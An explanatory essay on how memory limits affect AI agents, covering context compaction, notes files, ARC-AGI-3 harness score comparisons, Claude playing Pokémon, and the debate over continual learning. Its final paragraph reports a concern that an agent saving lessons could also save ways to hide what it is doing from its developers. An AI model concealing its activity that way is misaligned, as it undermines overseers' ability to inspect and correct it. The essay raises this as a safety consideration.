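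Even a complete archive would not be enough to determine whether an idea is new in an interesting sense. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change to a known method may solve a famous open problem, and that experts can need time to distinguish this from a significant new idea.

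## Where do memory limits hold back AI agents today?

An AI agent is a language model that a harness runs in a loop, so it can take an action, see the result and decide what to do next. In FunSearch, researchers decided in advance what every prompt would contain. An agent that plays a game or works on a program for days has to make many of these decisions itself, often before it knows what it will need.

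People blame "memory" for several different failures in AI agents, and a larger context window can fix only the first. Sometimes the information doesn't fit in the window. Sometimes it would fit, but the agent or its harness keeps the wrong part. And sometimes the agent has a complete record of what it did but is still no better at the job after a month.

### What agents do when the window fills up

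When a conversation gets too long, the simplest method is to drop the oldest text. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a less wasteful method, which OpenAI calls compaction: replacing the conversation with a summary. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, both do this. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each reply or action, and both products keep that reasoning in the conversation.

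A short summary can't preserve every difference between long originals, as the theorem on summarisation shows, so many agents also write notes to files. A file takes up no room in the context window until the agent opens it. Agents can also give parts of the job to subagents, which are further model instances. *Continual Harness* (Karten) describes a system in which the main model can call subagents, save memories and write reusable skills.

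In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) compares context management to human working memory. He compares retrieval, in which software searches a store and puts the closest matches into the prompt, to memory of particular events. Fine-tuning, which trains the weights further, is closer to how people acquire facts and skills.

Commenting on Herd's post, Gwern concluded that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations worked mostly by retrieval, because users reported that the model either recalled something from another conversation or didn't. If OpenAI had been adjusting the weights for each user, Gwern would have expected vaguer recall, with traces of all the recent conversations.

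### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small two-dimensional games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players get no instructions, so they must experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, while the best model at the time scored 0.37 per cent.

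The score for each level a model completes is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. At the launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. Only actions that change the game count, so a model can think as long as it likes. But a model that completes every level with 26 per cent more actions than the human player scores only 63 per cent. A model that forgets what a control does may have to try it again, and that lowers its score.

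In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8 per cent when it played games through ARC Prize's harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. If a screen has 64 by 64 cells, at most 42 screens fit within that limit.

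OpenAI then ran the model again, keeping its reasoning and compacting messages instead of dropping them. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. The window was about the same size in both runs, since OpenAI set its limit at 175,000 tokens and most of the text was grids, which take one token per character. The improvement therefore came from what was in the window rather than its size.

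This seems to contradict the deletion experiments on contest mathematics, in which models lost most of their earlier thoughts and often did just as well. But those models kept their last few thousand tokens, and they only needed more time to work out a lost result again. In a game, an agent learns facts by making moves, so it may need more moves to recover a lost fact.

ARC Prize now reports results separately for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context management that the developer designed for its model. For GPT-6 Astra, that meant keeping its private reasoning between requests and using compaction. The scores below are for games ARC Prize doesn't publish. They come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published the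 day Astra launched in September 2026. The first column shows the setting that controls how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

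The adapter runs were also faster and used fewer tokens. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels.

### How much of the gap is due to memory?

The model's weights were the same in both harnesses, and the adapter gave it no programming tools, so most of the gap probably comes from how much of its own history the model could access. Extra reasoning partly made up for the missing history. In the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum effort, while with the adapter the effort level hardly affected the score. A model that has lost its earlier conclusions can work some of them out again on each turn, as an algorithm with little storage recomputes its intermediate results.

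OpenAI added the two context management features one after the other and reports that both helped, but neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize gives separate scores for them, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The adapter still added 61.5 points with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should be little or no private reasoning to keep. This suggests that keeping the reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain. Oddly, in the Standard harness the model did better with no reasoning than with low effort. It may have put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which survived, but this is a guess.

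Training is another possible cause of the gap. OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation, so a harness that deletes that reasoning puts them in an unfamiliar situation. Moonshot AI warns of a similar problem with Kimi K3. If the model were trained to expect deletion, it might write down more of what it needs, and the gap might be much smaller.

A better model also needs less help managing its context. In ARC Prize's own harness, without the developer's context management, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7 per cent, a gain of 55 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is the fair comparison, rather than one that uses the 99.9 per cent Astra scored with that context management.

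ARC Prize keeps the simpler test partly because it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize also says a standard approach without provider-specific settings makes comparisons between models fair. But ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed about whether the older OpenAI interface in those tests lacked features that Anthropic's models already had.

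### Later scores and other harnesses

Other developers soon caught up with Astra. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. The list doesn't show which harness produced each score. Its GPT-6 score of 99.95 per cent matches the Provider Adapter result, so the other high scores may also rely on the developers' own context management.

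A model can do well on static puzzles and still do badly on these games. In ARC-AGI-2, a model works out a rule from a few examples that it can see all at once. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on that test but 2.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9 and 72.4 per cent. Differences between harnesses could explain part of this contrast, but ARC-AGI-3 also requires a player to explore and keep track of what it has found, which ARC-AGI-2 does not.

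Outside groups have reached similar scores with older models. ARC Prize lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 per cent, but NVIDIA reports 100 per cent for the same model inside its AVO agent system. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports nearly the same score with a general-purpose harness that let the model run commands and read, write and search files.

These gains are weaker evidence about memory because the agents also had tools that could do part of the reasoning. In a separate test with a code sandbox, ARC Prize watched Astra write its own software for a maze game with guards. Astra started with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat, for the guards' patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened. A program that simulates the game can be used to plan moves as well as store facts.

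A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

### Is there enough room in the window?

Models can now find things in very long texts. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model must pick out one of eight similar passages. Simon Willison reports on his blog that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3 per cent on texts of up to a million. Even that small drop could matter on a long job. If it meant a 3.7 per cent chance of error at each lookup, an agent would complete 20 lookups without a mistake only 47 per cent of the time.

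Combining many passages is harder than finding one. According to TNW, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Astra had become worse at long-context reasoning, even though it retrieves passages well. OpenAI acknowledges that a fuller window can slightly impair performance, and lists this as a drawback of dropping text only when the limit forces it. So an agent can benefit from clearing text from its window before the window is full.

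Agents on long projects still run out of space if they keep everything. By Epoch AI's figures, a million tokens hold at most half an hour of screenshots, so a 40-hour week would need at least 80 million. But an agent seldom needs every screenshot. Astra recorded a player's situation in one game as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which takes perhaps 20 tokens, while the whole screen would take thousands. ARC Prize found that Astra invented this kind of shorthand for objects, controls and multi-step plans. A chess master's chunks save space in much the same way, and both depend on knowing which features matter.

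Earlier models often got this wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models, which both scored below 0.5%. It describes Opus 4.7's problem as wrong compression and GPT-5.5's as a failure to compress. Models also carried false lessons from one level to the next, and a perfect memory would have preserved those lessons as well as the true ones.

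### Claude plays Pokémon

David Hershey of Anthropic had Claude play *Pokémon Red* to see how it handles very long tasks, as he explained in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*. Playing the game takes far more text than fits in a context window, so Claude has to rely on its notes. Viewers watched the attempts live for more than a year, as successive models took over.

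Playing Pokémon, Claude Opus 4.5 took about 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co., an office building with many floors, and just over 50,000 more to get through it. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, the model spent weeks checking and rechecking the floors for a key that was lying on the ground, partly because it had trouble keeping track of where it had been. It also failed to see the key on most visits and dismissed it as irrelevant on the others. A complete list of the floors it had searched might have made things worse by ruling out the floor with the key.

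Notes helped more when Opus 4.5 had to retrieve an item it had left behind, which it would need to push boulders near the end of the game. The model went back for the item quickly, but when *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up* appeared, it was stuck on the boulder puzzles of Victory Road, the last cave, after 230,000 steps. The post attributes much of the model's progress to persistence, since a person with Claude's weaknesses would have given up long before.

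Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in Pokémon in only about 30,000 steps. It solved the first puzzle there by generate-and-test, pushing a boulder onto every tile it could reach until it hit the switch. The later puzzles had more possibilities, and the model stayed stuck for months. One viewer recalled that it had made a note of what the switches looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory files. The files had plenty of room for the note, so the model misjudged what was worth keeping.

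Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* attributes this mainly to better vision, because the new model could see the switches. The model also took good enough notes on the boulder puzzles to re-solve them several times. The new harness let it store screenshots for reference and press more buttons in one turn, but no longer included a second Claude instance to check the player's decisions. Nobody has run the older models in the new harness, so it isn't clear how much these changes contributed.

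At about the same time, Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The two tests differ in many ways, including how they count success, but prior knowledge is probably an important difference. The models were trained on walkthroughs of *Pokémon Red*, so Opus 4.7 already had a rough plan of the whole game in its weights and needed notes mainly for local details. The games in ARC-AGI-3 were unfamiliar, so it had to keep everything it learned about their rules in working memory.

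Newer models seem to need less support. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of the same game, using only screen images. But qingze's blog post *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* notes that Anthropic published no harness code, step count or number of attempts.

### Can notes replace learning on the job?

People who debate continual learning disagree about whether an agent with fixed weights can become good at a job by keeping notes. Noosphere89, a commenter on Herd's post, thinks it can't. Drawing on an argument by Gwern, Noosphere89 says that models learn no new skills after release, that learning within the context is too weak to matter, and that all but the simplest tasks require constant learning. On this view, the lack of lasting memory is probably the only thing preventing AI from doing all of a remote worker's job.

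Herd imagines an employee who knows a lot but can't form new memories. This employee could follow written instructions, but even data entry has odd cases and common errors that people learn to spot. A manager could keep adding to the instructions, but that would be maddening, as Herd reports it is with agents. He also suspected that tests of how long a task AI can complete might favour tasks that need little memory. Still, he expected retrieval, context management and fine-tuning to improve without a breakthrough. In April 2025 he thought the main obstacle was that agents weren't yet competent enough to manage their own memory.

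People on the other side of the dispute think large context windows, good notes and frequent new models will provide most of the benefit. Humans may need to absorb knowledge so thoroughly only because they can hold so little in mind at once. Someone reading ten words a second would take about 21 hours to read 750,000 words of notes, or roughly a million tokens. A model can process that much in minutes and then have all of it available at once. If developers also release a new model every few months, its weights can include much of what the world has learned since the previous one.

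The ARC-AGI-3 results count against the claim that learning in context is too weak to matter. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games without any change to its weights, and then needed fewer actions than the median person. But ARC Prize stresses that the games are closed and deterministic. They also take far less time to learn than a profession.

Notes can also pass what one model has learned to another. Agno, which sells agent software, reports in *ARC-AGI Arcade* that Google's small Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.3 on the public games on its own and 96.4 with manuals written by GPT-5.6. With the manuals, it also used a third as many tokens per game. The manuals seem to cover the same games it played, so the test shows that notes can replace exploration of a known task, but not that reading them made the model better at new games.

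Skills are hardest to transfer when nobody can put them into words. An agent can save a procedure as a program, like the script that GPT-4o wrote for the Game of 24 and reused, and the program will keep working equally well. Recognising a switch on the floor of a cave is harder to save. Opus 4.6 had to describe the switch in a note, while Opus 4.7 could see it because training had improved its vision. Notes also take up limited space in the context window, and an agent that doesn't recognise a situation won't know which note to look up.

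Releasing new models often doesn't solve this for private knowledge. A new model won't have learned why one company's accounts department rejects certain invoices unless someone has trained it on that company's records. Providers could train a separate model for each customer, but Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, another commenter on Herd's post, points out that they could then send a customer's requests only to the machines holding that customer's weights. Normally they can send any request to any idle machine. Fine-tuning has also made models forget earlier learning, although Herd thinks newer methods have nearly eliminated this problem.

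Herd worried mainly about safety, because an agent that can save useful lessons can also save beliefs its developers never intended, including ways to hide what it is doing. Developers can read and delete a note far more easily than they can find a belief in the weights, so they have a reason to prefer notes even if training the weights would make the agent more skilful.
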